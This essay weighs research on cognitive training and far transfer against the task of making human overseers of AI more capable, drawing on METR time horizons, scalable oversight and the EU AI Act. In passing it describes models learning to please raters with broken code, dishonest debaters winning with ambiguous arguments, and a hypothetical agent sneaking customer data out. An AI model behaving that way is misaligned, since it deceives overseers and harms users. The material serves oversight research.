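# What the failure of far transfer in cognitive training means for upskilling human overseers of AI

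## What do overseers of AI do, and how might they be made better at it?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means checking what an AI system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. Overseers rate a system's answers, judge its arguments, audit its actions or hold the power to override it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) reduce the job to monitoring and intervening. They add that a person can intervene only if they understand enough to see that something is wrong and have enough control to do something about it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly defines oversight as having at least one human operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can step in.

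AI systems keep improving while their overseers mostly do not, so on a growing number of tasks the person checking a system has less knowledge than the system does. One response is to make overseers more capable. Whether that can work depends partly on whether practice at one mental task makes people better at others, which psychologists have tested for more than a century. They usually find that practice helps with closely related tasks and little else. This limits what training programmes for overseers can be expected to achieve, though it counts against some programmes much more than others.

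### Four jobs

Companies train chatbots partly on human ratings. A rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the one that seems better, and training then pushes the model toward the kind of answer raters pick. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. If the judges prefer tidy programs that crash to ugly ones that work, the model learns to write tidy programs that crash.

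Raters are often not specialists. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) recruited 416 people through the online platform Prolific and paid them $15 for a session of about an hour. The raters took one item at a time and said how confident they were on a five-point scale. Some items were questions of fact. Others were plans from an AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as answering questions), and the rater had to say whether the plan was safe.

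A second job is to judge between two arguments. Developers have one copy of a strong model look for flaws in another copy's answer, and a person decides which is right. Suppose the question is whether a tenant can end a 90-page lease early. One copy answers yes, and the other points to a clause on page 71 that takes away that right. The judge can then decide by reading that clause instead of mastering the whole lease. However, the AISI agenda describes human trials at OpenAI in which dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous wording, or with long arguments whose flaw was very hard to find.

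Auditors review what an agent has done or is about to do. For example, a coding agent asked to speed up a database might also add a line that copies customer records to an outside address, and the auditor has to decide whether that line is a mistake, sabotage or a legitimate backup. Usually an automated filter raises the alarm and a human confirms it before anyone takes a disruptive step. AISI expects this to be difficult because the auditor may never have seen the code before, and because nearly everything that arrives for review will be fine, which makes it hard to keep paying attention.

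Other overseers approve or override a system already in use. Gaube and colleagues give the example of an AI tool that reads CT scans of the head, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist looks at the scan and the tool's output and makes the diagnosis. A senior radiologist may audit those diagnoses later, while a safety officer watches for a gradual decline in the tool's accuracy.

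Mistakes in some of these jobs affect more people than mistakes in others. A radiologist who wrongly accepts the tool's output harms one patient, whereas a mistake that raters share becomes part of how the model behaves with everyone.

### How much there is to check

The best-known measure of how much work AI can do on its own comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives models tasks that skilled people have also done, and measures each task's length by how long those people took. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Horizons were about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and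 harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

An agent can deliver 27 hours of work, more than three working days, all at once. A reviewer who spends a tenth of that time checking it needs nearly three hours. Roughly half of the results at that length are failures, because METR's time horizon is set at a 50% success rate. A program can identify the failures on METR's tasks, but in ordinary work a person often has to do it.

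The exact number of hours should be treated with some caution. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times as large as the differences between individual people would shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to about 62 hours. The trend matters more for overseers, and it held up, with the doubling time changing by less than 10% in every variation.

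Automatic scoring also overstates how well models perform. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents do substantially worse when graders assess the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. Models do even worse when the work is mostly judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the results useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Human reviewers are therefore most needed for work that has no answer key.

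### Scalable oversight and its bottlenecks

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people reliably supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are at the task. They usually turn a hard judgement into easier ones. The lease debate, for example, reduces what a person has to check from 90 pages to one clause. Other methods give the rater an AI assistant, or divide a large task into parts that a person can judge one at a time.

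There is serious doubt about the step where the parts are recombined. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper on handing safety research to AI agents, concerns "fuzzy" tasks, where human approval is no sign that the work is correct. It also warns that debate and similar methods may fail because they have no good way to add up correlated evidence. For example, if three checks each miss a given fault 20% of the time and fail independently, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. If they share a blind spot and always fail together, the figure is still 20%, and the two extra checks raise confidence without catching the fault any more often.

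All these arrangements ultimately depend on people, so people's limits matter. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name five bottlenecks in *AI alignment is a human problem*. People's judgement is biased and shifts with context, their values differ and are disputed, their attention and capacity for work are limited, they are weak at counterfactual reasoning, and they struggle to verify work beyond their expertise.

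Decades of laboratory work have documented biases in human judgment. An irrelevant third option shifts people's choice between two others, a number they have just seen pulls their estimates toward it, and they stop searching once something looks good enough. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, argues that the same biases affect the ratings used to train commercial models. Raters can also disagree because their values differ, and two careful raters may disagree about whether a blunt answer is honest or cruel without either having made an error. Attention and throughput are a further limit, for example when an auditor has three hours of reading per delivery and forty deliveries in the queue. Some judgments require counterfactual reasoning, which means working out what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a backup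 that an agent deleted would have been needed. Finally, people who don't know a field often cannot verify a claim in it, however long they look.

Training could not ease all five problems. Better-trained raters will still disagree about values, because the disagreement is not a lack of skill. The remedy for the forty-item queue is more staff or better filters. A more capable person might make a difference to biased judgement, counterfactual reasoning and verification, though these three probably need different kinds of help.

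Efforts to improve oversight can build on the fact that ordinary raters sometimes know things an AI model gets wrong. Shi and colleagues gave 3,957 safety-related items to committees of three raters working without AI help. The committees were right on 62.5% of the items and the AI model on 65.3%. On 12.7% of the items the committees were right and the model was wrong, so someone who always chose correctly between their answers would have scored 78.0%. The researchers had picked tasks on which models do badly, so these figures are weak evidence of how often AI errs in general.

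### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets legal requirements for the competence of overseers. Article 4 requires organisations that supply or use AI systems to take measures to give their staff sufficient "AI literacy", taking into account the staff's experience and the setting. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and give too little weight to evidence against it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

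The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes Article 14 of the EU AI Act as requiring overseers to stay alert to automation bias. But the Act requires a system that allows people to stay alert, which puts much of the burden on whoever designs it.

Article 4, which places a literacy duty on organisations, began to apply on 2 February 2025. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 for most of the high-risk duties, including Articles 14 and 26. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those duties to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 at the latest for AI inside regulated products. It also proposed replacing the Article 4 duty with one on governments to encourage literacy. The date that binds a particular system is therefore best checked in the current consolidated text rather than the 2024 one.

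None of the three articles sets a test of whether an overseer can catch errors. An employer could send everyone on a one-day course, keep the certificates and reasonably argue that it had trained them. Experiments would be needed to show whether the course helps anyone notice a bleed that the CT tool missed. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

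### Ways to make an overseer more capable

The auditor reading the database agent's code could be given general training, either through memory exercises and puzzles meant to strengthen her thinking as a whole, or through a course in logic and statistics that teaches particular rules. She could instead practise the oversight task itself, checking hundreds of past deliveries with planted faults and learning after each one what she missed. Another proposal is to look for "superjudges", on the model of the people who do best in forecasting tournaments.

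The employer could also rely on domain expertise and give the job to a database security engineer, who may not need to be taught how to spot a suspicious export. That engineer learned by doing the work for years, and the World Economic Forum asks how the next engineer will learn if agents now do that work.

Another option is to give the auditor tools. A test suite or a program that lists every outside address in the code finds the suspicious line however skilled she is. The last option is AI assistance, in which a second model reads the code and tells her where to look. This can save hours, but she could misjudge the second model too.

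The options differ in how much transfer they require. Memory exercises help only if the benefit extends to code review, a task very different from the exercises. Practice with planted faults requires less transfer, from faults that a trainer invented to faults that an agent produced. An expert working in her own field needs hardly any, and a tool does not depend on the auditor's general abilities at all.

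Much of the AISI agenda is about changing how raters work together and how their answers are combined, which can make a group more accurate even if no member learns anything. Its questions include whether to give more weight to confident raters, whether to pool several people's answers, whether discussion before rating helps, and whether raters should be able to question the model.

A more drastic proposal is to raise human intelligence through biotechnology. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people a step or two beyond Einstein might catch their own rationalisations and be able to tell a real solution to the AI alignment problem from one that only feels like a solution. It calls the plan very uncertain and says that it would need years or decades, and that AI companies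 would have to stop first.

The blogger tsvibt works on human intelligence amplification (HIA). In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt defends it against the objection that more clever people would mean more people building dangerous AI. Part of the reply is that cleverer researchers would more easily see the danger in what they were building, though tsvibt concedes that very smart people can also talk themselves into false beliefs.

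Experiments on cognitive training vary what people practise and leave their biology alone. If memory games fail to make people cleverer, that is therefore no reason to think a genetic change would fail too, and a successful genetic change would not be evidence that memory games work.

### How to tell whether training worked

Suppose a company picks 50 of its code reviewers at random and gives them twenty hours of practice at memorising strings of digits. They then take two tests. In the first, they memorise strings of letters. This task is closely related to what they practised, so improvement on it is near transfer. In the second, they look for faults in 50 pieces of code, each containing one fault. This task is only loosely related to the practice, so improvement on it would be far transfer, which is the improvement the company wants.

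The trained reviewers find 32 faults on average. Another 50 reviewers, who carried on with their ordinary week, find 30. To judge whether two faults is a lot, researchers divide the difference by the spread of scores, the standard deviation, which measures how far individuals typically fall from the average. The result is the effect size:

g = (average of trained group − average of comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

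With a standard deviation of 5 faults, g is 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained reviewer does better than about 66% of the comparison group, which would be a decent result for a training programme.

The gain may also be an illusion. The trained reviewers knew they were being trained to improve, so they may have expected to do better and tried harder on the test, while the others had no such reason. An active control group addresses this by having a third set of 50 reviewers spend the same twenty hours on something engaging that should not help, such as general-knowledge quizzes, so that expectation and attention match.

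| Test | Trained group | Comparison group | Standard deviation | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found, against reviewers who did nothing extra | 32 | 30 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Faults found, against the quiz group | 32 | 31.5 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Letters recalled, against the quiz group | 9 | 7 | 2 | 1.0 |

The gain in fault-finding shrinks by three quarters when it is measured against the quiz group instead of the reviewers who did nothing extra. The gain in recalling letters remains large. A company that looked only at the letter test, or made comparisons only with the reviewers who did nothing extra, would conclude that its programme worked.

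Even the remaining 0.1 might reflect no true effect. With 50 people in each group, chance can move g by about 0.4 in either direction. A study would need roughly 1,600 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a true effect of 0.1. Training experiments rarely come near that size, so researchers pool the results of many small ones.

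## Does practising mental tasks improve thinking in general?

Cognitive training means practising demanding mental tasks in the hope of improving thinking in general. Many programmes train working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind and work with it while ignoring distractions. People with a larger working memory tend to score higher on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems without relying on what one already knows. If working memory contributes to fluid intelligence, then training it should improve reasoning, and an auditor who played memory games in the evenings might find more faults in code.

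Training working memory may not improve reasoning, even though the two abilities are correlated. Redick, Shipstead and colleagues (2013) point out in *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training* that the two share only about half of their variance. Training could therefore improve the part of working memory that is unrelated to reasoning.

### The n-back task

The best-known exercise is the dual n-back. In the version that Redick and colleagues used, a square appears in one of eight positions on a screen while a voice reads out one of eight letters, and a new pair arrives every three seconds. The player has to decide whether the square is where it was n steps earlier, and whether the letter is the same as it was n steps earlier. With n set to 2, a game might begin like this:

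| Step | Square | Letter | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | top left | K | none |
| 2 | bottom right | T | none |
| 3 | top right | K | right key (same letter as step 1) |
| 4 | bottom right | R | left key (same position as step 2) |

If the square and the letter both match, the player presses both keys. At step 5 the player compares the current pair with the one from step 3, so they have to forget the older pairs and keep the newer ones in order while more arrive.

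Each block has 20 + n pairs. If the player gets more than 90% right on both the squares and the letters, n goes up by one for the next block, and if accuracy falls below 70%, n goes down by one, so the game stays hard as the player improves. Over 20 sessions of 20 blocks each, a player sees roughly 9,000 pairs.

### The 2008 result and the attempts to repeat it

Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues (2008), in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory*, reported that practising the dual n-back raised fluid intelligence, and that more practice raised it further. Their volunteers trained for about 25 minutes a day for 8, 12, 17 or 19 days, while the comparison groups did no training. Before and after this period, both groups took an intelligence test that involved picking the missing piece of a grid of abstract patterns. According to a later paper, *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much)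 More than Working Memory Capacity*, training accounted for 7% of the variance in the final intelligence scores. The result drew wide attention because psychologists had generally thought that fluid intelligence was close to fixed in adults. Companies soon added the dual n-back to commercial brain-training programs.

Redick and colleagues found several problems with the study. The headline figure combined results from four separate experiments, some with only seven or eight people in a group. The people who trained for eight days took a different intelligence test from everyone else. The 19-day group had 20 minutes for its test, while the 12-day and 17-day groups had 10 minutes for the same test. The apparent effect of extra practice was therefore mixed up with these differences in testing. Taken separately, two of the four experiments showed a gain in reasoning.

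They then ran a more careful trial with 73 people aged 18 to 30. One group did 20 sessions of dual n-back. A second did 20 sessions of a visual search game, looking for a letter F among Es and Ts, which also became harder as players improved. The game made a good active control because earlier work had found that skill at visual search does not depend on working memory. A third group did no training. The researchers avoided telling participants that they were in a training study, and tested everyone three times on 17 tasks. Eight of these measured fluid intelligence and three measured multitasking. In one of the multitasking tasks, people watched a simulated radar display and judged whether aircraft were on a collision course, which is closer to an overseer's work than a pattern puzzle. Both trained groups became much better at the task they practised, but neither improved more than the untrained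 group on any of the 17 tests.

Clark, Lawlor-Savage and Goghari (2017), in *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, ran a similar trial online with 76 people aged 18 to 40. For six weeks, one group played n-back games on the commercial site Lumosity, a second played games that reward quick responses, and a third did no training. The n-back group played for 13 to 14 hours, and their average n rose from 1.8 to about 5.5, but they gained no more on the reasoning and memory tests than the other two groups.

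Scores on several of those tests rose between the first sitting and the second, but by about the same amount in all three groups, probably because people do better on a kind of test they have seen before. An employer that tested only its trained staff would have credited the training with this gain. Clark and colleagues also calculated how much more likely the results were if training made no difference than if it did. The ratio was between 3 and about 9 for all but two of the tests, which counts as moderate evidence that training had no effect and is more informative than failing to find an effect.

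Most AI overseers are older than the students who usually take part in this research. The closest match to a workforce is *Dual N-Back Working Memory Training in Healthy Adults* (Lawlor-Savage and Goghari, 2016), in which 57 people aged 30 to 60 trained on dual n-back or speed games for five weeks and showed no improvement in reasoning, working memory or speed. In *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, trainees kept their n-back gains for at least six months but showed no benefit on tasks they had not practised.

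Each of these trials had only around 20 to 30 people per group. That is enough to rule out the dramatic gains in the early reports but not a gain of 0.1, which might matter to a company with thousands of raters.

### Pooling the evidence

An ordinary meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, giving larger studies more weight. A second-order meta-analysis takes a weighted average of the results of several meta-analyses, after ensuring that no study is counted twice. It then compares how much those results differ with how much they would differ by chance alone.

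*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined 14 meta-analyses in this way, with 332 samples and 21,968 participants. Four of them covered near transfer, from working memory training to other memory tasks. The other ten, with 233 of the samples, covered far transfer to abilities such as reasoning, language and mental speed. They included working memory training, video games, music lessons, chess lessons and "exergames", which combine mental games with physical exercise.

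| Studies included | Near transfer (g) | Far transfer (g) |
|---|---|---|
| All control groups, uncorrected | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| All control groups, corrected for publication bias | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Active control groups only, uncorrected | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Active control groups only, corrected for publication bias | 0.19 | 0.00 |

Publication bias arises because researchers and journals are more likely to publish a positive result than a null one. Chance affects the results of small studies the most, so the small studies that get published tend to be those in which chance inflated the effect. The main correction fits a line relating each study's effect to its imprecision, then uses that line to estimate the effect a perfectly precise study would show.

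An effect of 0.12 would put the average trainee ahead of about 55% of the untrained group, compared with 50% if training had no effect. This is equivalent to a little under two points on an IQ scale. The code reviewers in the earlier example, who find 30 faults out of 50 with a standard deviation of 5, would find 30.6. The 0.12 estimate is optimistic because it includes studies whose comparison groups did nothing. With active controls, the gain falls to 0.2 of a fault, and correcting for publication bias removes it.

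The correction involves some judgement. For action video games, the standard method gave an effect of −0.42, which would mean that the games do serious harm, so Sala and colleagues used another method. Where no method showed a clear benefit, they generally chose the estimate closest to zero, which favours a null result. These choices make little practical difference here, because the uncorrected effect with active controls was only 0.04. Their ordinary meta-analysis of all 134 samples with active controls gave an effect of 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.07. A tiny average benefit is therefore still possible, but not one large enough to change how well people oversee AI.

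Near transfer held up much better, though the effect was smaller in adults than the overall average. With active controls and the correction, the effect on other memory tasks was 0.49 for typically developing children and 0.14 for adults.

Even this may not mean that anyone's memory improved. People who practise remembering sequences probably learn tricks, such as grouping items, that work on any similar test. Sala and colleagues favour this explanation because working memory is so closely tied to reasoning and school performance that a real increase should improve those too. Harrison, Shipstead and colleagues, in *Working Memory Training May Increase Working Memory Capacity but Not Fluid Intelligence*, found the same pattern with a different exercise, in which people remember items while doing a second task. Practice improved performance on similar tasks with new materials but did not improve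 fluid intelligence.

### Chess, music and video games

Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability, and trained musicians also do well. Chess and music may make people cleverer, or people who are already good at such tests may be more likely to take up these activities and stick with them. Only experiments can separate the two explanations.

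Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, pooled experiments in which children took chess or music lessons. The overall effect was 0.34 for chess and 0.16 for music. For music, they could also split the results by comparison group. The effect was 0.25 against children who did nothing extra, but only 0.03 against children who did some other activity. Working memory training showed a similar drop, from 0.18 to 0.05. Most of the apparent benefit seems to come from the excitement of a new activity and the expectation of improving.

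There is much less evidence on chess. Only one of the chess experiments in that analysis had an active control group, and the later second-order analysis included three that did. The average effect in those three was close to zero, but three studies are too few to support a firm conclusion.

Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, report that the laboratory behind the best-known positive findings on action video games obtained much larger effects than anyone else. Other researchers found that some of its papers had left out results or presented the same participants as separate samples, and the laboratory has since published several corrections.

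### Objections to the null result

In 2019 a group of 48 researchers led by C. Shawn Green published recommendations for the field. They objected to grouping programmes under a label such as "brain training". They argued that programmes differ, so each will have its own pattern of effects. An average across n-back, chess and piano lessons could therefore hide one programme that works among several that don't. They also said that differences in method made studies very hard to compare, and asked for more funding for better studies.

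Gobet and Sala reply that this is a claim one can test. If programmes really differ, their average effects should be more spread out than luck would make them. The calculation is a subtraction:

true variance = observed variance − variance expected from sampling error

The ten far-transfer averages, before any correction, had a variance of 0.00129. Chance alone would produce a variance of 0.00235, so it could account for all the variation between programmes. The same test did find real differences in near transfer, where the observed variance of 0.01116 was about four times what chance would produce. The method can therefore detect differences, at least when they are large.

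A textbook example from the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter shows how easily luck can look like a pattern. A computer generated the results of 30 studies of the link between job satisfaction and commitment to an employer, all from a single true correlation of 0.33, and assigned the size of each organisation at random. The resulting correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.56, and the link looked stronger in large organisations than in small ones. A reader who didn't know the data were simulated could easily build a theory on that difference.

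This is a good answer to anyone who points to a few successful programmes as proof that some kinds of training work. It is weaker evidence about each individual programme, because the test has little power where there are only three or four studies, and it doesn't cover programmes that nobody has tried. Still, anyone selling a new programme now has to show that it is an exception.

Researchers also disagree about whether the type of control group affects the results. Au and colleagues (2020) compared studies with active and passive controls and found no meaningful difference, which would undermine the main reason for discounting the positive results. Gobet and Sala answer that this analysis counted some studies more than once and mixed near transfer with far transfer, and that expectations have little influence on near transfer. They also count a control group as active only if its activity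 is mentally demanding. One laboratory in Padua that regularly reported large benefits for older people often had its control group fill in biographical questionnaires, which few people would expect to improve their thinking. When another team compared the same training with a demanding visual search game, the far transfer disappeared.

Some researchers argue that training helps certain people even if the average effect is zero. Gobet and Sala object that others would then have to be getting worse, which they consider absurd because there is no reason a memory game should damage anyone's thinking. Their objection holds if many people benefit, but not if only a few do. If one trainee in ten gained half a standard deviation and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would be 0.05 standard deviations, which is within the range the pooled data allow. But nobody has shown how to identify such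 people in advance. Choosing those who gained most during a trial doesn't work, because people who score unusually badly on a first test tend to do better on the second whether or not they train.

The null result for music is more open to challenge. *Near and far transfer: Is music special?*, a reanalysis of the data from a 2020 paper by Sala and Gobet, puts the effect of music training at 0.234 standard deviations, enough to place the average trained child ahead of about 59% of the comparison group. The objection is that the original comparison left out tests close to what the music pupils had practised but kept tests close to what the control groups had practised. If one group learns music and another gets language lessons, a language test measures far transfer for the first and near transfer for the second. Music training could therefore have a real effect and still appear useless in that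 comparison. Gobet and Sala's 2022 article does not address this reanalysis and still counts music among the programmes with no effect. Since the disputed studies are of children, even a real benefit from music would be weak evidence about training adults at work.

### Newer evidence from older people

Much recent research tests whether training can slow mental decline in old age. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults*, reviewed eight trials with 722 people who had mild cognitive impairment, a condition between normal ageing and dementia. Far transfer straight after training averaged 0.23, with a confidence interval from −0.35 to 0.81, but the average fell to 0.00 when one trial was excluded. At least twelve weeks after training ended, the figure was 0.02. There were serious concerns about bias in all eight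 trials. Because the participants were cognitively impaired and mostly over 60, the review also tells us very little about healthy people of working age.

Healthy older people seem to respond similarly. Sutton, Catling and colleagues (2025), in *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?*, randomly assigned 103 people aged 60 to 84 to use the brain-training app Peak or play ordinary card and board games for three months. The Peak group improved at the app's games but gained no more than the other group on tests of memory, speed, attention or language, even on a memory test very similar to one of those games.

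The largest trial in the field, known as ACTIVE, also enrolled older adults. Sutton and colleagues note that its training in processing speed produced gains in processing speed that were still present two and ten years later. These gains are impressively durable, but they are in the ability that people had practised. Gobet and Sala conclude that ACTIVE has produced no compelling evidence of far transfer, either to other cognitive tests or to everyday skills. Its investigators have also followed participants over the long term to see who develops dementia. A lower rate of dementia would be a very good reason for older people to do the training, but it could occur without the training making any healthy 35-year-old better at reasoning, so employers cannot use it to decide whether to buy the training for their auditors.

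### Training athletes' eyes and brains

Nearly all of these studies measure success with another test. In sport, researchers can measure the performance people care about, and the participants are often healthy adults with a strong motive to improve. Companies sell athletes devices that are supposed to sharpen general perception or attention, and they usually begin their pitch by pointing out, correctly, that players have to make split-second decisions.

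In *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* (2024), the sports scientist Job Fransen argues that these products do not work as claimed. One example is stroboscopic glasses, which intermittently block vision so that the wearer has to pick up information faster. Studies have found that training with them improves several visual abilities, such as sensitivity to motion, but results for performance in sports such as ice hockey, badminton and football are inconsistent or negative.

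Fransen also describes a review by Harris and colleagues of commercial training devices. Only four of the studies reviewed tested real-world performance realistically, and only one of those was in sport. In that study, nine footballers trained with Neurotracker, and their coaches then rated their passing as more accurate than that of seven players in a control group. Their dribbling and shooting did not improve. With so few players, all from one team, and no blinding, one success out of three measures is weak evidence. Fransen's article is an opinion piece and covers only a selection of the research, but it shows how little testing these products receive before teams buy them. A company that wants to sharpen its overseers' attention could easily make the same mistake of buying a product that has had little testing, because the sales argument would sound just as reasonable.

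### Schooling and IQ

The best evidence that intelligence scores can be raised comes from schools. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) reviewed research on whether extra years of education raise IQ and concluded that they do. Sala and colleagues accept that the effect is fairly consistent, but describe the effect on general ability as modest.

Researchers disagree about what the gain consists of. An IQ score combines results from several kinds of task. The test Clark and colleagues used, for example, includes vocabulary and mental arithmetic, which schools teach directly, as well as puzzles with blocks and patterns. A pupil who stayed on for another year could therefore score higher by learning more words and becoming quicker at sums, without becoming any better at solving unfamiliar problems. If schooling raised general ability, scores should rise on all the tasks, and most on those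 that depend most on general ability. Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary investigated in a 2015 study whether education improves general ability or specific skills, and Sala and colleagues cite the study in support of the view that it improves specific skills.

On either view, schooling gives little support to brain training. A school year contains roughly a thousand hours of lessons, while Clark and colleagues' volunteers spent 13 or 14 hours on n-back. If that much varied teaching produces a modest gain, we shouldn't expect a few weeks of one memory game to produce a noticeable one. Most overseers have also finished their education, and another year of general schooling would be an expensive way to improve their ratings. But a short course could, like school and unlike memory games, teach facts and rules that apply to many subjects, such as the rules of probability.

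## Do lessons in reasoning carry over to new subjects?

A memory game is meant to enlarge a capacity that people use in all their thinking, whereas a lesson in probability teaches them a rule. The rule that small samples are unreliable applies to dice, voters and patients alike, and people can use it without a bigger working memory. A course in reasoning could therefore help an auditor even if it didn't raise her fluid intelligence, so the failure of n-back training doesn't settle whether such a course would work.

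Psychologists were long sceptical of these courses too. For centuries European schools taught Latin, mathematics and logic partly in the belief that these subjects train the mind, an idea called formal discipline. In the early 1900s Edward Thorndike found that people who practised estimating the areas of rectangles of one size and shape improved little at estimating those of a different size and shape. He concluded that the mind has thousands of separate capacities, each needing its own training. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988), Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett replied that psychologists had tested only a few kinds of rule, such as how to estimate areas or solve a particular puzzle, and had wrongly assumed that all other rules would transfer as badly.

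### Teaching the law of large numbers

The law of large numbers is the rule that larger random samples tend to be closer to the population they came from. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, taught it to adults and high school students from the New Jersey suburbs. One group read four pages about estimating the share of red and blue gumballs in an urn, then watched an experimenter draw samples of 1, 4 and 25 from a real urn. A second group read three everyday problems with model answers, and a third did both, which took 25 minutes. One comparison group got no lesson, and the other got a one-sentence definition with a brief example.

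All 347 people then wrote answers to a set of problems. In one problem, a traveller plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which one pays better. A coder who did not know which lesson each person had received marked whether each answer used a statistical idea, such as the small number of plays, and whether it used the idea well.

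| Lesson | Answers that used a statistical idea | Share of those that used it well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% |
| One-sentence definition | 44% | 58% |
| Urn lesson only | 56% | 67% |
| Worked examples only | 54% | 66% |
| Urn lesson and examples | 64% | 71% |

The share of all answers that used statistics well, found by multiplying the two columns, doubled from about 23% with no lesson to about 46% with the full lesson. The one-sentence definition had almost no effect, so the full lesson did more than remind people of something they already knew.

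The problems came from three broad areas. Some involved an obvious source of chance, such as a lottery. Some involved things that can be measured, such as athletic results, and the rest were matters of personal judgement, such as which college a student would like. All the worked examples involved measurable things, yet they helped just as much with problems from the other two areas. In a second experiment, with 166 undergraduates, three groups each studied examples from a different area, and no group had a particular advantage on problems from the area it had studied.

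The 25-minute lesson carried over from an urn of gumballs to the choice of a college, which is a very different problem. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Education and a Civil Society* cites the experiment as evidence that less than an hour of teaching can change how people reason about everyday events. But the conditions were favourable. Fong and colleagues gave the test straight after the lesson, and told trained people in the instructions that the law of large numbers might help with many of the problems. They also deliberately left out problems that almost no untrained person gets right.

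In a 1991 experiment, Fong and Nisbett trained people with examples from either sport or ability testing, then tested them on both subjects. Trainees tested immediately did equally well on both. After two weeks, trainees did better on the subject of their own examples, but still beat untrained people on the other. Lauretta Reeves and Robert Weisberg objected in 1993 that the trainees may have reasoned by comparison with examples they remembered, without learning an abstract rule. If so, a course for overseers should draw its examples from the kind of work they will check.

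### From dice to eight patients

Suppose an auditor learns about samples by rolling dice. A fair die lands on an even number half the time. In eight rolls, six or more even numbers come up about 14% of the time. In 80 rolls, 60 or more even numbers, which is the same 75%, come up less than once in 200,000 attempts. The typical gap between the share in a sample and the true share is the standard error:

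standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the true share and n is the number of rolls. When p is 0.5, the typical gap is about 18 percentage points for eight rolls and under 6 points for 80.

A month later, an AI research assistant gives her a ten-page report recommending a drug. The report includes a plausible account of how the drug acts on the immune system and a figure of 75% for treated patients who improved. An appendix gives the number of patients as eight, and about half of people with this illness get better without treatment. The calculation is the same as it was for the dice, and a useless drug would do at least this well about one time in seven.

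The calculation takes a minute, but first she has to see that it is needed, and the report doesn't look like a problem about dice. She has to recognise that the 75% is an estimate from a sample, find the sample size and ask how many patients would have improved anyway.

She also has to know the rule's limits. If only 1% of patients recovered without treatment, six recoveries out of eight would be very strong evidence for the drug, even though the sample is just as small. And if the AI had picked these eight from 200 patients because their results looked good, the problem would be how they were selected, and picking 80 the same way would not fix it.

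Fong and colleagues checked whether their lesson made people wrongly object to sample size. On four of the seven problems that could reveal this mistake, the lesson made no noticeable difference. On the other three, about 16% of trained people made the mistake, compared with about 10% of untrained people. On one of those three, it was more common among people who had only had the urn lesson, probably because that lesson didn't cover how large a sample needs to be. An employer testing a course like this should include plenty of sound reports, because reviewers who learned to object to everything would also catch more faults.

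Noticing that a statistical rule applies seems to be harder than applying it. Across all the groups in the first experiment, people used a statistical idea in 75% of their answers to problems where chance was obvious, 48% of those about measurable things and 33% of those about personal judgement. When they did use one, they used it about equally well in all three areas.

To find out whether people use statistical reasoning without a prompt, Fong and colleagues telephoned 193 male students on an introductory statistics course, half in the first week of term and half in the last. The caller said it was a survey of opinions about sport, and no student voiced suspicion. One question was why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. The statistical answer is that the award goes to someone who has just had an exceptional year, and exceptional years seldom come twice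 in a row. At the start of term 16% of students gave a statistical answer, and at the end 37% did. On a second baseball question, the share rose from 50% to 70%.

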